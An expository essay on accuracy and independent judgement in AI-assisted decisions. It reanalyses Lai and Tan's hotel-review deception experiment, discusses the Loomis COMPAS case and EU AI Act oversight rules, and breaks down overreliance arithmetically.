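# Human Accuracy and Independent Judgement in AI-Assisted Decisions

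## Accuracy and independent judgement as two aims of AI assistance

In AI-assisted decision-making, a machine-learning model (a program that has extracted statistical patterns from past cases) offers an answer, and a person decides what to do with it. For example, a judge may read a computed risk score before sentencing, or a doctor may look at a scan alongside a program's diagnosis. People who set up such arrangements usually want more correct answers, but they also want the person to keep thinking. These two aims can conflict, as a small task can show.

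In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) asked people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or made up. One review praised a Chicago hotel as the cleanest its writer had ever stayed in, with a large bathroom, a good pool and no street noise. Above this review, some participants saw a machine's prediction that it was genuine, along with a note that the machine was approximately 87% accurate. People who got no help were right about 51% of the time, no better than chance.

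A participant who accepts every answer the machine gives can expect about 87 right answers over 100 reviews instead of 51. The extra 36 all come from the machine, and she would score the same without reading the reviews. She also passes on all 13 of the machine's mistakes, because she cannot tell them from its correct answers. Measured by task accuracy, the share of cases in which the person's final answer is correct, the help has worked very well.

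### Three things called independent judgement

"Independent judgement" can mean having the final say, as a person does when she makes every decision herself with AI help. It can also mean reasoning to the answer oneself, or being able to decide later, when AI help is no longer available.

Suppose a booking site hires her to sort reviews and gives her the program for a year. Her name stands against every verdict in the site's records. She reads the first few dozen reviews closely, hears from a supervisor that the program is nearly always right, and stops reading. Then the program breaks down for a week, and she is back at a coin toss with a year's experience in the job. She had the final say throughout. She gave up the reasoning early on, and whatever ability she might have built by practice never came. (How often real people end up like this is a matter for experiment.)

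There are other cases in which a person has one of the three without another. An experienced moderator may approve everything without checking it on a busy afternoon and still be able to do the work unaided the next morning. A trainee may think hard about each review while her supervisor makes the decision. Someone else may reason carefully from the words a program has marked but be unable to do the work without the marks.

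Most of what people hope for from a human decision-maker depends on that person's reasoning and lasting ability. Independent judgement in this fuller sense means reasoning from the evidence to one's own answer, so that one can reject wrong advice and also decide without advice. People need the final say to act on their judgement, but having it is weak evidence that they exercised any. Lai and Tan use a different term, human agency, for how far the decision remains the person's own. They place each type of help on a spectrum from full human agency to full automation, according to how strongly they expect it to steer people. That ordering is reasonable, but it is an assumption because they did not measure how much anybody reasoned.

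### The vocabulary of relying on a machine

The machine's answer for one case, such as "deceptive", is its predicted label. The following rate is the share of cases in which the person's final answer matches that label. Lai and Tan call this share "trust", which is an awkward name because trust is ordinarily an attitude and following is a behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish the two in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance. A person may distrust a system but have to rely on it anyway, or think highly of it without ever having checked its advice.

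The rate at which people follow an AI's advice does not show whether they were wise to follow it. Underreliance is rejecting the AI's answer when it is right, and overreliance is accepting it when it is wrong. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) write in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is the most frequent kind of error in experiments on people who work with AI. They regard it as a way of giving up agency and accountability while appearing to keep both.

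The desired outcome is discrimination, which in this literature means following right advice more often than wrong advice. A participant who accepts everything has no underreliance, complete overreliance and no discrimination. With enough discrimination, a person and a machine can reach complementary performance, where the two together are more accurate than either alone. For the hotel reviews, that would take more than 87 right answers in 100, which requires the person to overturn more of the machine's wrong answers than of its right ones. This is difficult for someone who starts at 51% accuracy. Vasconcelos and colleagues found little evidence in earlier experiments that people and machines achieve complementary performance, even with explanations.

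An explanation is information about why the machine gave its answer. Designers hope that it will help people discriminate, on the theory that a bad reason gives away a bad answer. The main kinds are these:

- Highlights mark the words that weighed most in the machine's answer. Signed highlights also show which answer each word favours, for instance with one colour for "genuine" and another for "deceptive".
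- Similar examples are past cases that resemble the one in hand. For a doubtful review, the screen might show the most similar genuine review and the most similar deceptive one from the material on which the developers trained the program.
- Written reasons are sentences that argue for the answer, much as a colleague might.

Any of these can appear with the predicted label or without it. Lai and Tan left the signs off their highlights to avoid revealing the label, since a review full of words in the "deceptive" colour would have made the label easy to guess.

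### The basic experiment

Much of the evidence comes from variants of one design. Researchers collect cases with known answers, randomly assign participants to one type of help or to none, and compare how the groups do. Random assignment matters because people who choose to rely on AI probably differ in skill or patience from people who don't, and comparing self-selected groups would mix that difference up with the effect of the help.

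The known answers matter just as much, since without them nobody can tell overreliance from sensible reliance. In the hotel task, the answers are known because an earlier team paid people to write the deceptive reviews. Courts seldom have known answers, because a judge who sends a man to prison does not find out whether the man would have reoffended on probation.

In many experiments, the person first answers alone, then sees the machine's answer and gives a final one. Without the first answer, researchers can't tell whether a person who agrees with the machine followed it or would have given the same answer anyway. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies since 2018 that used objective metrics to measure whether people relied on the right advice. Twenty used this two-step form and four used the one-step form, so some used both. But asking for a first answer makes people do some reasoning they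 might otherwise have skipped, so the results may not carry over to a workplace where the machine's answer is on the screen from the start.

This design fixes one of the three things called independent judgement, the final say, in advance, because the participant always gives the last answer. It shows participants' reasoning only indirectly, mainly through what they do when the machine is wrong. It doesn't show whether they can decide later without help unless the researchers add an unaided test. In addition, 20 of the 22 studies used novices, and a radiologist or a judge may behave differently.

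### Why the more accurate machine does not simply decide

If a machine is right 87% of the time and a person 51%, the quickest way to raise accuracy is to let the machine decide alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues make this point about tasks where the gap is that wide. Lai and Tan distinguish between kinds of task. In recognising objects in photographs, people set the standard and automation saves labour. In bail decisions, efficiency matters less, and there are ethical and legal objections to leaving people out. Lai and Tan also argue on ethical grounds that a government should not have the authority to block information automatically, as it might with supposed fake news. Better accuracy would not remove that objection. A program cannot be held accountable, and a state that silences or imprisons someone owes that person a decision-maker who can give reasons and be held accountable for them.

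As a legal example, Lai and Tan cite the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors had charged Loomis as the driver in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from one to ten by comparing the defendant with a group of similar people. COMPAS rated Loomis high-risk on all three of its scales, and the judge mentioned the assessment when he ruled out probation. Loomis appealed, arguing in part that he could not test the accuracy of the scores because the company behind COMPAS treats its method as a trade secret.

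He lost. The court let judges keep using COMPAS, but within limits. A score may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether the offender can live under supervision in the community. The judge must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Any report with a COMPAS score must also carry written cautions, including that the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as high-risk. The court expected judges to use their own discretion about each defendant. It cited guidance from the state's corrections department, which expects staff to disagree with such a score in about 10% of cases.

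These limits secure the judge's final say and try to secure his reasoning as well. Whether they manage the latter is doubtful. The trial judge said afterwards that he would have passed exactly the same sentence had he never seen the score, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin concluded that he had given it little or no weight. He may have been right. But nobody can rerun a sentencing without the score, and a judge who had leaned on it heavily could cite the seriousness of the crime and the criminal record just as easily. (A randomised experiment does supply the missing comparison, if only on average and over many people.)

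Lawyers had similar doubts at the time. In Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the law professor Christopher Slobogin said that, all else being equal, a high score will still make a minimum sentence much less likely. *Criminal Law Recent Case* (2017), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, argued that the written cautions were unlikely to help judges decide how much weight a score deserves.

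European Union law addresses the same concern. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the EU AI Act, requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much.

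The high-risk class includes some tools very similar to those in the experiments. Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces the list, which includes police lie detectors and programs that assess the risk of reoffending. The European Commission also counts lie detectors used at the border. A filter for hotel reviews would fall outside the class. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines say that human involvement does not affect the classification, so vendors cannot avoid it by arguing that a person makes the decision.

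These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. For AI inside regulated products, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 August 2028.

Even once it applies, Article 14 may achieve less than it seems to promise. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, observe that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias, and that it divides responsibility for reducing the bias unevenly between providers and the organisations that deploy the systems. People who are aware of a bias can still be affected by it. Article 14 also gives overseers the power not to use the system in a particular situation, which presupposes someone who can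 do the work without it, but it contains no general duty to maintain that ability.

Keeping a thinking person involved has a practical purpose even where no law requires it, because machines fail and someone has to notice. An accuracy figure describes only the cases it was measured on. Lai and Tan's 87% comes from reviews of 20 Chicago hotels, and they mention that copying a genuine review word for word would defeat any program that sees only the text. The Wisconsin court had a similar concern about COMPAS. The program compared defendants with a national sample, nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and the court held that such tools need constant monitoring as populations change. The evidence from California was unsettled. A 2007 report to its corrections department could not recommend COMPAS for use on individuals. A 2010 report called the program reliable, although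 its scale for violent reoffending fell short of the conventional standard.

An auditor, rather than the person who decides each case, can monitor the program by testing it every month on new cases with known answers. This is probably the better safeguard when such cases are easy to obtain, but often they are not. The truth about a defendant can take years to emerge, and the truth about a review may never emerge. In the meantime, the earliest warning is likely to come from someone who looks at a case and finds the program's answer odd. A moderator who accepts every label gives no such warning. If the program's accuracy fell from 87% to 60% overnight, her record would still show complete agreement.

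## The hotel-review experiment

Lai and Tan wanted to find out how little help from a machine is enough to make people more accurate. They wanted to keep that help minimal so that people would keep their agency. Each group received a different level of help, ranging from none to a label with a claim about how good the machine is.

### The reviews and the classifier

The reviews come from a collection of 800 genuine and 800 invented reviews of 20 Chicago hotels, which other researchers assembled between 2011 and 2013. Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) built the positive half for *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*. They took five-star reviews of the city's 20 most popular hotels from TripAdvisor and had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, invent positive reviews of the same hotels. They kept 20 genuine and 20 invented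 reviews for each hotel. Ott and two of those colleagues later added 800 negative reviews. Lai and Tan write that all the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, but the catalogue entry *Deceptive Opinion Spam Corpus v1.4* (2022) lists six websites, including Expedia and Yelp, as sources for the genuine negative reviews.

The invented reviews are certainly fake, but some of the reviews labelled genuine may be fake too, because nobody checked that each reviewer had stayed at the hotel. According to *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021), the collectors filtered the online reviews to remove possible spam, which makes fakes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

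Lai and Tan trained a classifier on 80% of the reviews and held back the other 320 for testing. They chose a linear support vector machine, a simple kind of model that looks at which words a review contains and ignores their order. Training gives every word a weight. A word that is commoner in invented reviews pushes the score one way, and a word that is commoner in genuine ones pushes it the other way:

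score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x records the occurrence of one word in the review, each w is that word's weight, and b is a constant. A score above zero means, say, "deceptive", and a score below zero means "genuine". The classifier correctly labelled 87% of the 320 held-back reviews.

More elaborate models existed in 2019, but this one already beat people by a wide margin and is easy to explain. It computes the label entirely from word weights, so displaying the words with the largest weights in a review shows much of what produced the label. Explanations from AI systems don't always do this.

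### The participants and the nine conditions

The participants came from Mechanical Turk, as had the fake reviews. All were in the United States, had completed at least 50 tasks and had an approval rate of at least 99%. They practised on three reviews, learning the correct answer after each guess, and then had to pass an attention check. Each person then judged 20 of the test reviews under a single condition. Each condition had 80 people and so produced 1,600 judgements, five for each test review.

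Participants earned five cents a review, plus two cents for each correct answer. The task took 11 minutes on average. Someone who guessed at random could expect about $1.20 and someone who always copied the machine about $1.35, so participants had a financial incentive of only about 15 cents to be careful.

Four of the groups never saw a label. The control group saw the review and two buttons, "Genuine" and "Deceptive". A second group also saw two similar reviews from the training material, one genuine and one deceptive. A third group saw the review with the ten words that had the largest weights highlighted in a single colour. The fourth group saw a heatmap of the same ten words in shades of blue, with darker shades for larger weights.

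The other five groups all saw the machine's label. One group saw nothing else, one also saw the two similar reviews, and one also saw the heatmap. A fourth also saw a sham heatmap, in which the program had coloured an equal number of words at random. Only the fifth group was told that the machine "has an accuracy of approximately 87%", and that group saw no explanation.

This is roughly the spectrum from full human agency to full automation. The control group stands at one end, and beyond the group with the accuracy statement lies a machine that decides alone. (The sham heatmap is there as a check, since no designer would want to offer one.) Lai (2022), in *Empowering Humans in Human-AI Decision Making*, her doctoral thesis, reprints the study with the exact values from its charts:

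| What the participant saw with the review | Accuracy | Following rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% | – |
| Similar examples | 54.4% | – |
| Plain highlights | 55.9% | – |
| Heatmap | 57.6% | – |
| Label | 61.9% | 64.4% |
| Label and similar examples | 69.7% | 74.8% |
| Label and heatmap | 72.5% | 78.7% |
| Label and random heatmap | 69.3% | 73.4% |
| Label and "87%" statement | 74.6% | 79.6% |
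| *Machine alone* | *87.0%* | – |

### Explanations without a label

Untrained people are bad at telling fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. The control group was 51.1% accurate, and *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* reports that earlier judges of the same collection did slightly better, with 57% accuracy for positive reviews and 61% for negative ones.

Explanations alone helped a little. The gain over the control group was 3.3 percentage points with similar examples, 4.8 with plain highlights and 6.5 with the heatmap. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the help had no effect. By the conventional threshold of p < 0.05, the gains were statistically significant for the highlights (p = 0.006) and the heatmap (p < 0.001), but narrowly missed significance for the examples (p = 0.056).

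Lai and Tan expected the heatmap to beat the plain highlights because earlier work on visual search had found graded shading useful. They also expected both to beat the examples, which require reading two more reviews. The three ranked in that order, but the heatmap did not significantly beat either of the others, so Lai and Tan rejected the hypothesis.

Marked words may have helped so little because the highlights didn't show which way each word pointed. A participant who saw "my" in dark blue could tell that the word mattered to the machine's prediction, but not whether it counted for or against the review. The three practice reviews may have filled this gap for some people. One was deceptive and full of highlighted "my"s, and a participant explained afterwards that he had tried to match that pattern. Lai and Tan suspect that the highlights might not have helped at all without the practice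 reviews. They suggested teaching people the patterns beforehand, which Lai and other colleagues later tested.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) also gives a more general reason to expect little from such displays. It proves that an explanation computed from the case and the machine's answer adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both and knows how they relate to the truth. Real people can still gain from the explanation, but only if it helps them get more out of the review than they would have unaided. In the hotel task, they would need to recognise what a marked word indicates about the writer, and most people did not know.

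### What the label added

The label alone raised accuracy to 61.9%, significantly above the 57.6% with the heatmap alone. Adding the similar examples, the heatmap or the accuracy statement to the label raised accuracy to between 69.7% and 74.6%, and adding the random heatmap raised it to 69.3%. All of these improvements over the label alone were significant.

These tests overstate the strength of the evidence. Treating all 1,600 judgements in a condition as separate observations nearly reproduces several of the published p-values from the percentages. But each person made 20 of those judgements, and people surely differ in how readily they go along with a machine. Allowing for that would widen the margins of error. Large differences, such as 51.1% against 74.6%, would easily remain significant, but a gap of two or three percentage points deserves little weight.

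Even the best group scored 12 points below the machine, although they could have copied its labels. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *Beyond AI advice* and concluded that participants fell short both because they followed the machine too little and because they had difficulty telling its right labels from its wrong ones.

Part of the explanation may be that participants had a poor sense of their own ability. In the exit survey, they chose one of four bands to estimate how many of the 20 reviews they had judged correctly. Across the study, about 42% chose the right band, 40% guessed too low and 18% too high. One man who had managed a hotel and read many guests' comment cards hoped he had been "pretty accurate", but he got 10 out of 20. People who don't know they are guessing have no particular reason to defer to a machine, especially when they haven't been told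 how accurate it is.

### How often participants followed the label

People who saw only the label matched it in 64.4% of cases. This overstates how much they relied on the label, because there were only two possible answers and a person who ignored it would have matched it about half the time by chance.

Suppose participants adopted the label in some cases and tossed a coin in the rest. A following rate of 64.4% would then mean they adopted the label in about 29% of cases. The heatmap group's 78.7% would mean about 57%, and the 79.6% of the group with the accuracy statement about 59%. These are rough illustrations, since real participants were not tossing coins, but they suggest that the heatmap and the accuracy statement each roughly doubled the label's influence.

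The experiment can't show how many of the matches came from deference, because the label was on the screen from the start. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), a later experiment on the same task, participants first answered alone.

The random heatmap, which coloured words regardless of the label, raised the following rate from 64.4% to 73.4%. The real heatmap raised it to 78.7%, significantly more than the random one did. Lai and Tan conclude that even irrelevant details increase people's trust, but that people also get some value from the real weights beyond a placebo effect.

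The first conclusion is secure, but the second is less certain. A heatmap that marks "my" and "luxury" may look more credible than one that marks "of" and "the", and participants may have followed the labels more often for that reason, without learning anything about the review. They followed correct labels somewhat more often than incorrect ones, but a higher overall following rate is not evidence that the heatmap increased that difference.

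### False claims about the machine's accuracy

If participants were using the 87% accuracy figure to judge how far to trust the machine, a lower figure should have made them more cautious. Lai and Tan tested this by telling other groups that the same machine was 70%, 60% or 50% accurate. They left these conditions out of their spectrum and do not recommend them, because the statements were false.

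The claimed accuracy made little difference. In Lai's figures, participants followed the label in 78.6% of cases when told the machine was 70% accurate, 76.9% when told 60%, and 74.5% when told 50%. With two possible answers, a machine that is right half the time is no better than guessing, so anyone who believed the 50% claim should have ignored the label. Yet participants given that claim followed it 10 percentage points more often than people told nothing about the machine's accuracy. Perhaps any official-sounding figure made the machine seem tested, or perhaps "50% accurate" sounds like a modest recommendation to people who don't think about it.

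A small change of wording removed most of this effect. When the statement added that the machine "is correct 5 out of 10 times", the rate at which people followed it dropped to 66.8%, which was not significantly different from the rate when they saw the label alone. Psychologists have long found that people handle frequencies better than percentages, and Lai and Tan take their result as another instance. Their evidence for this is limited, though, because the same kind of addition to the 60% claim lowered the rate only from 76.9% to 74.3%, still far above that of the group that saw no figure. The rewording may have helped people recognise that 50% accuracy is no better than chance, without making them much better at weighing accuracy in general.

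The machine was 87% accurate throughout, so participants who sensibly discounted its supposedly useless advice scored lower. Those who read "50%" scored 70.1%, and those who read the clearer version scored 65.1%. A higher score in this experiment could therefore result from misunderstanding the accuracy information on the screen.

### Do explanations moderate the tradeoff?

Lai and Tan conclude that there is a tradeoff between human performance and human agency. It is hard to improve accuracy much without showing people the machine's label, but showing it, especially with a claim of high accuracy, risks taking the decision away from them. They also conclude that explanations moderate this tradeoff. People reached 72.5% accuracy when shown the label with a heatmap, close to the 74.6% they reached when shown it with the accuracy statement. Lai and Tan argue that a heatmap primes people less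 strongly than an explicit claim that the machine is very good. A designer could therefore get nearly the same accuracy while leaving people more agency. In the abstract, they write that explanations "can moderate this tradeoff", but in the conclusion they use the more cautious "may".

The experiment measured accuracy, but agency was only assumed from each condition's place on the spectrum. The argument therefore depends on the premise that a heatmap pushes people less than an accuracy claim, which the experiment did not test directly.

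How often people followed the label is an indirect test of the premise, and the results don't support it. People followed the label in 78.7% of cases with the heatmap and 79.6% with the accuracy statement, which is practically the same. Compared with the label alone, the heatmap raised following by 14.3 percentage points and accuracy by 10.6, while the accuracy statement raised them by 15.2 and 12.7. If following the label more often means having less agency, the heatmap improved accuracy slightly less relative to the agency people lost, although differences this small could be due to chance.

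Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result with a different method in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They divided participants' shortfall from ideal performance into two parts, one from following the machine too much or too little overall and one from following it in the wrong cases. The first part was about the same with the heatmap and the accuracy statement, but the second was smaller with the accuracy statement. They suggest that knowing the machine's accuracy helped people tell when it was more likely than they were to be right. This is a little hard to believe, because the same statement appeared above every review and so could not show which labels were doubtful. Still, their analysis provides no support for the heatmap.

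A defender of Lai and Tan could reply that following is a poor measure of lost agency, because it counts a participant who studies the blue words and finds them convincing the same as one who clicks on whatever the machine suggests without thinking. This is a fair point, and the completion times fit it. The group with the accuracy statement finished fastest of all nine, in 8.3 minutes on average, so the heatmap group must have taken longer. The slowest group, which saw similar examples and no label, took 14.4 minutes but had three times as much to read. However, the heatmap group may not have spent its extra time reasoning about the reviews.

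The exit survey addressed the question more directly by asking participants whether the hints had influenced their decisions. In the group with the label and heatmap, those whom Lai and Tan count as finding the hints useful scored 77.6%, against 68.9% for the others. This difference still doesn't show whether participants thought about the hints, because when the machine is far better than the person, people who let it influence them will score higher either way.

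The effect of the random heatmap is harder for the defender to explain. It raised how often participants followed the label by 9.0 points, compared with 14.3 for the real heatmap, and raised their accuracy by 7.4 points, compared with 10.6. Most of the benefit therefore did not depend on which words were blue. A participant who follows the label more often because of random colouring is not judging the machine's reasons, because the colouring does not show her any.

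One can even argue that giving people the accuracy statement respects them more, because it was true and gave them an excellent reason to follow the machine. Someone who can't tell a fake review from a real one makes a sound decision if she defers to a program she knows is right 87% of the time. She has reasoned about whom to believe, if not about the review. The heatmap group deferred almost as often without this information. However, people who were falsely told that the program was right 50% of the time deferred nearly as much as those who were told 87%, which weakens the argument. The figure seems to have reassured many participants more than it gave them a reason to defer.

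So the experiment supports a narrower claim than the published one. In this task, adding a heatmap can raise people's scores by most of the amount that an accuracy statement does. It is still unclear whether the heatmap leaves any more of the decision to them.

### How far the results carry

The tradeoff between accuracy and independence may be largely due to the choice of task. When the person is right 51% of the time and the machine 87%, nearly any departure from the machine's answer lowers accuracy on average. Guo and colleagues calculated that even an ideal decision-maker using both the human's and the machine's answers would barely beat the machine alone, and they call the design poorly suited to studying complementary performance. In a task where people know things that the machine doesn't, independent judgement could raise accuracy instead of lowering it.

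Berger and colleagues provide some evidence that the hotel reviews are an extreme case. Using ten sets of data, they simulated having a person and a machine judge separately, with a second person breaking any tie, and compared this with ordinary advice from the machine. The separate judgements did better in all ten. When the advice came with explanations or other additions, the separate judgements did worse in only three of 16 comparisons. All three were from the hotel experiment, where the tie-breaker was guessing and so couldn't add much.

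The same feature probably explains why the heatmap looked so useful. Anything that makes people follow a much better machine will raise their scores, but it will help them little, and may do harm, if the machine is only about as good as they are. Guo, Ustun and Hullman cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, about half of which included explanations. It found that explanations did not significantly improve people's decisions.

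The participants were crowdworkers with about 11 minutes' experience of the task. Lai and Tan acknowledge that these workers may not represent the wider population but argue, reasonably, that they are a better stand-in for ordinary users than machine-learning experts would be. A professional moderator would have more at stake than the crowdworkers' two cents a review, and would eventually learn something about the program's mistakes.

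The reviews are also artificial. The classifier learned to separate fake reviews that people were paid to write from reviews posted on travel sites, and a hotel owner praising his own hotel may write differently from either group. Exactly half the reviews were fake, which is unlikely on a real site. If 50 reviews in 1,000 were fake and the classifier were right about 87% of each kind, it would catch about 44 fakes and mislabel about 124 genuine reviews, so roughly three out of four "deceptive" labels would be wrong. A moderator who had learned from this experiment to follow the classifier would do a lot of harm by treating those genuine reviews as fake.

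Finally, the experiment used a simple model from 2019, whose workings can be written in one line. Its explanations were coloured words, which accurately reflected how the model worked. Lai and Tan expected people to find the explanations of more complex models harder to interpret, and they proposed adding reasons in the form of narratives. Language models now write such reasons fluently for almost any answer. If random blue highlighting could raise the rate at which people followed the machine by 9 points, a well-written paragraph supporting a wrong label might raise it much more, but this experiment had no condition to test that.

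## Where the gain in accuracy comes from

Even a random heatmap beside the machine's label raised people's accuracy from 61.9% to 69.3%. Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen, and how to tell help that makes people better at judging the machine from help that only makes them follow it more.

### Accuracy as two following rates

In a task with two possible answers, a participant can end up with the correct one in two ways. Either the machine is right and she follows it, or the machine is wrong and she goes against it. Let p be the machine's accuracy (not to be confused with a p-value), r the share of right labels she follows, and w the share of wrong labels she follows. Right labels that she follows make up p × r of all cases, and wrong labels that she rejects make up (1 − p) × (1 − w). Her accuracy A is the sum of the two:

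A = p·r + (1 − p)·(1 − w)

This is bookkeeping, so it holds however she reaches her answers.

Lai and Tan report r and w for each of the five groups that saw a label. People who saw only the label followed 65.1% of the right labels and 60.0% of the wrong ones. With p at 0.87, the formula gives 0.87 × 0.651 + 0.13 × 0.400 = 61.8%, and the reported accuracy was 61.9%. The formula fits the other groups equally well. The last column of the table gives the accuracy each group would have at the same following rates if the machine were right half the time.

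| Shown with the label | r | w | r − w | A, calculated | A, reported | A if p were 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 65.1% | 60.0% | 5.1 | 61.8% | 61.9% | 52.6% |
| Similar examples | 75.5% | 69.8% | 5.7 | 69.6% | 69.7% | 52.9% |
| Heatmap | 79.4% | 74.1% | 5.3 | 72.4% | 72.5% | 52.7% |
| Random heatmap | 74.5% | 65.9% | 8.6 | 69.2% | 69.3% | 54.3% |
| "87%" statement | 81.1% | 69.8% | 11.3 | 74.5% | 74.6% | 55.7% |

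The calculated figures are all 0.1 too low because 87% is rounded. They match exactly if the machine labelled 279 of the 320 test reviews correctly and 41 incorrectly.

Compared with the label alone, the heatmap raised r by 14.3 percentage points and w by 14.1. Over 100 reviews, people gained about 12.4 correct answers by following more of the machine's right labels and lost about 1.8 by following more of its wrong ones, which accounts for the whole 10.6-point improvement. The gap between r and w, which measures discrimination, only rose from 5.1 points to 5.3, so the benefit came from people following the machine more often, not from better discrimination. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2023) also distinguishes, in general terms, between the quantity and quality of people's reliance, and treats their effects on accuracy separately.

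If help raises both following rates by the same amount d, accuracy changes by (2p − 1) × d, where p is the machine's accuracy. With an 87% accurate machine, each extra point of following adds about three quarters of a point of accuracy. With a machine that is right half the time, extra following would not change accuracy, and the heatmap's advantage over the bare label would shrink from 10.6 points to 0.1. With a machine that is right 30% of the time, the heatmap would make people 5.6 points less accurate than the bare label would.

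These projections assume that r and w would stay the same if the machine got worse. Lai and Tan varied the accuracy they claimed for the machine but never its real accuracy, so their results can't show whether this is true. Their participants hardly reacted to being told that the machine was 50% accurate, so they might not react to a machine that really was. But a bad machine makes different mistakes from a good one. The 41 reviews this classifier got wrong were presumably hard cases. A classifier that was 50% accurate would also get easy ones wrong, and people might catch those mistakes more often. In that case w would fall and people would do somewhat better than the last column suggests.

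The accuracy statement seems to have done something more than the heatmap, since it raised r by 16.0 points and w by only 9.8. But the evidence is much thinner than it looks from the 1,600 judgements per group, because each w in the table comes from only about 205 judgements (41 wrongly labelled reviews, each judged five times). The heatmap group followed the machine in about 152 of these and the accuracy-statement group in about 143, a difference of about nine judgements.

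A rough calculation that treats every judgement as independent gives a margin of error of about seven points for the gap between r and w in any one group, and nine or ten points for a comparison between two groups. The statement's apparent advantage over the heatmap is within the margin for two groups. For the same reason, the heatmap could have modestly improved or worsened discrimination, even though it appeared to have no effect.

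Lai and Tan found that all five groups followed the machine's correct labels more often than its wrong ones, and concluded that people can "somewhat" tell them apart. The difference was statistically significant in only two groups, the one with the accuracy statement and the one with the random heatmap. A random heatmap is unlikely to help people find the machine's mistakes when a real one doesn't, so it's probable that people in every group had a slight ability to find them and that the experiment was too small to measure it well.

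### When it pays to overrule the machine

A participant who copied every label would be right as often as the machine. Compared with that, she gains a correct answer each time she overrules a wrong label and loses one each time she overrules a right label. She therefore beats the machine only if (1 − p)(1 − w) is greater than p(1 − r), which rearranges to:

(1 − w) / (1 − r) > p / (1 − p)

The left side is how many times more likely she is to disagree with the machine when it is wrong than when it is right. The right side is the odds that the machine is right, which for the hotel classifier are 0.87 / 0.13, or about 6.7. The measured value of the left side was 1.1 for people who saw only the label, 1.3 with the heatmap and 1.6 with the accuracy statement.

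None of the groups came close. People given the accuracy statement overruled about 20 of every 100 labels. About 16 of those labels were right and 4 were wrong, so overruling them left people 12 points less accurate than the machine.

The threshold rises steeply as the machine becomes more accurate. It is 1 for a machine that is right half the time, 1.5 at 60%, 3 at 75% and 19 at 95%. A person with a ratio of 1.6 would improve on a machine with an accuracy of up to about 61%, if her following rates stayed the same.

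We can also work out the ratio for a person who ignores the machine. Suppose she is right in a share h of cases and her mistakes are unrelated to the machine's. When the machine is wrong, she disagrees with it if she is right, which happens with probability h. When the machine is right, she disagrees if she is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − h. Her ratio is therefore h / (1 − h), which exceeds p / (1 − p) only if she is more accurate than the machine. The unaided group was right in 51.1% of cases, which would give a ratio of 1.04.

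However, a less accurate person can still improve accuracy if she overrules the machine rarely and for good reasons. The threshold applies to whichever cases she chooses to overrule. A moderator who knows that a hotel has no pool can reject the label "genuine" on a review that praises the pool. Suppose she finds such reasons to reject one in ten wrong labels and, mistakenly, one in 200 right labels. Her ratio is 20, and she adds just under one correct answer per 100 reviews to the machine's score. This gain is small, but it still counts as complementary performance, and it requires her to accept almost all of the machine's other labels.

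Comparing the rates of overreliance and underreliance can mislead, because the first is a share of wrong labels and the second a share of right ones. In 100 reviews, the heatmap group accepted about 10 wrong labels and rejected about 18 right ones, yet its overreliance rate was 74.1% and its underreliance rate was 20.6%. Guo and colleagues describe a related contradiction in the literature. A person who does better with the machine than alone, but worse than the machine, would seem to rely on it too little. Yet researchers who count errors in the usual way often find that the main loss comes from accepting wrong advice.

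Their solution is to compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and knows how reliable each source is. When the machine is much better than the person, even this ideal decision-maker accepts many of its wrong labels, because nothing available to her shows that they are wrong. Accepting a wrong label then counts as a mistake in reasoning only to the extent that she had grounds for doubt.­

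### Why matching answers overstate influence

Splitting the following rate by right and wrong labels does not remove the matches that happen by chance. When the heatmap group matched 74.1% of the wrong labels, the machine had not talked them out of the correct answer in 74.1% of those cases. If they would have got half of these reviews wrong anyway, the label did harm in about 24% of them, or roughly 3 of the 13 wrong labels in every 100 reviews. (Half is a guess. A fake review that fools a classifier may be unusually convincing to people too.)

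Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that this difference matters ethically. A doctor who would have found a cancer unaided but misses it because she follows a program's wrong advice is in a different position from one who would have missed it anyway. A final answer that matches wrong advice could come from either doctor.

In the two-step design, people answer once before seeing the machine's advice and again afterward, so researchers can distinguish reliance on the advice from independent agreement with it. If the first answer already agrees with the machine's, the case provides no evidence of reliance and researchers set it aside. If it disagrees, the person must either switch or keep the first answer, and either choice can be right or wrong.

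### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

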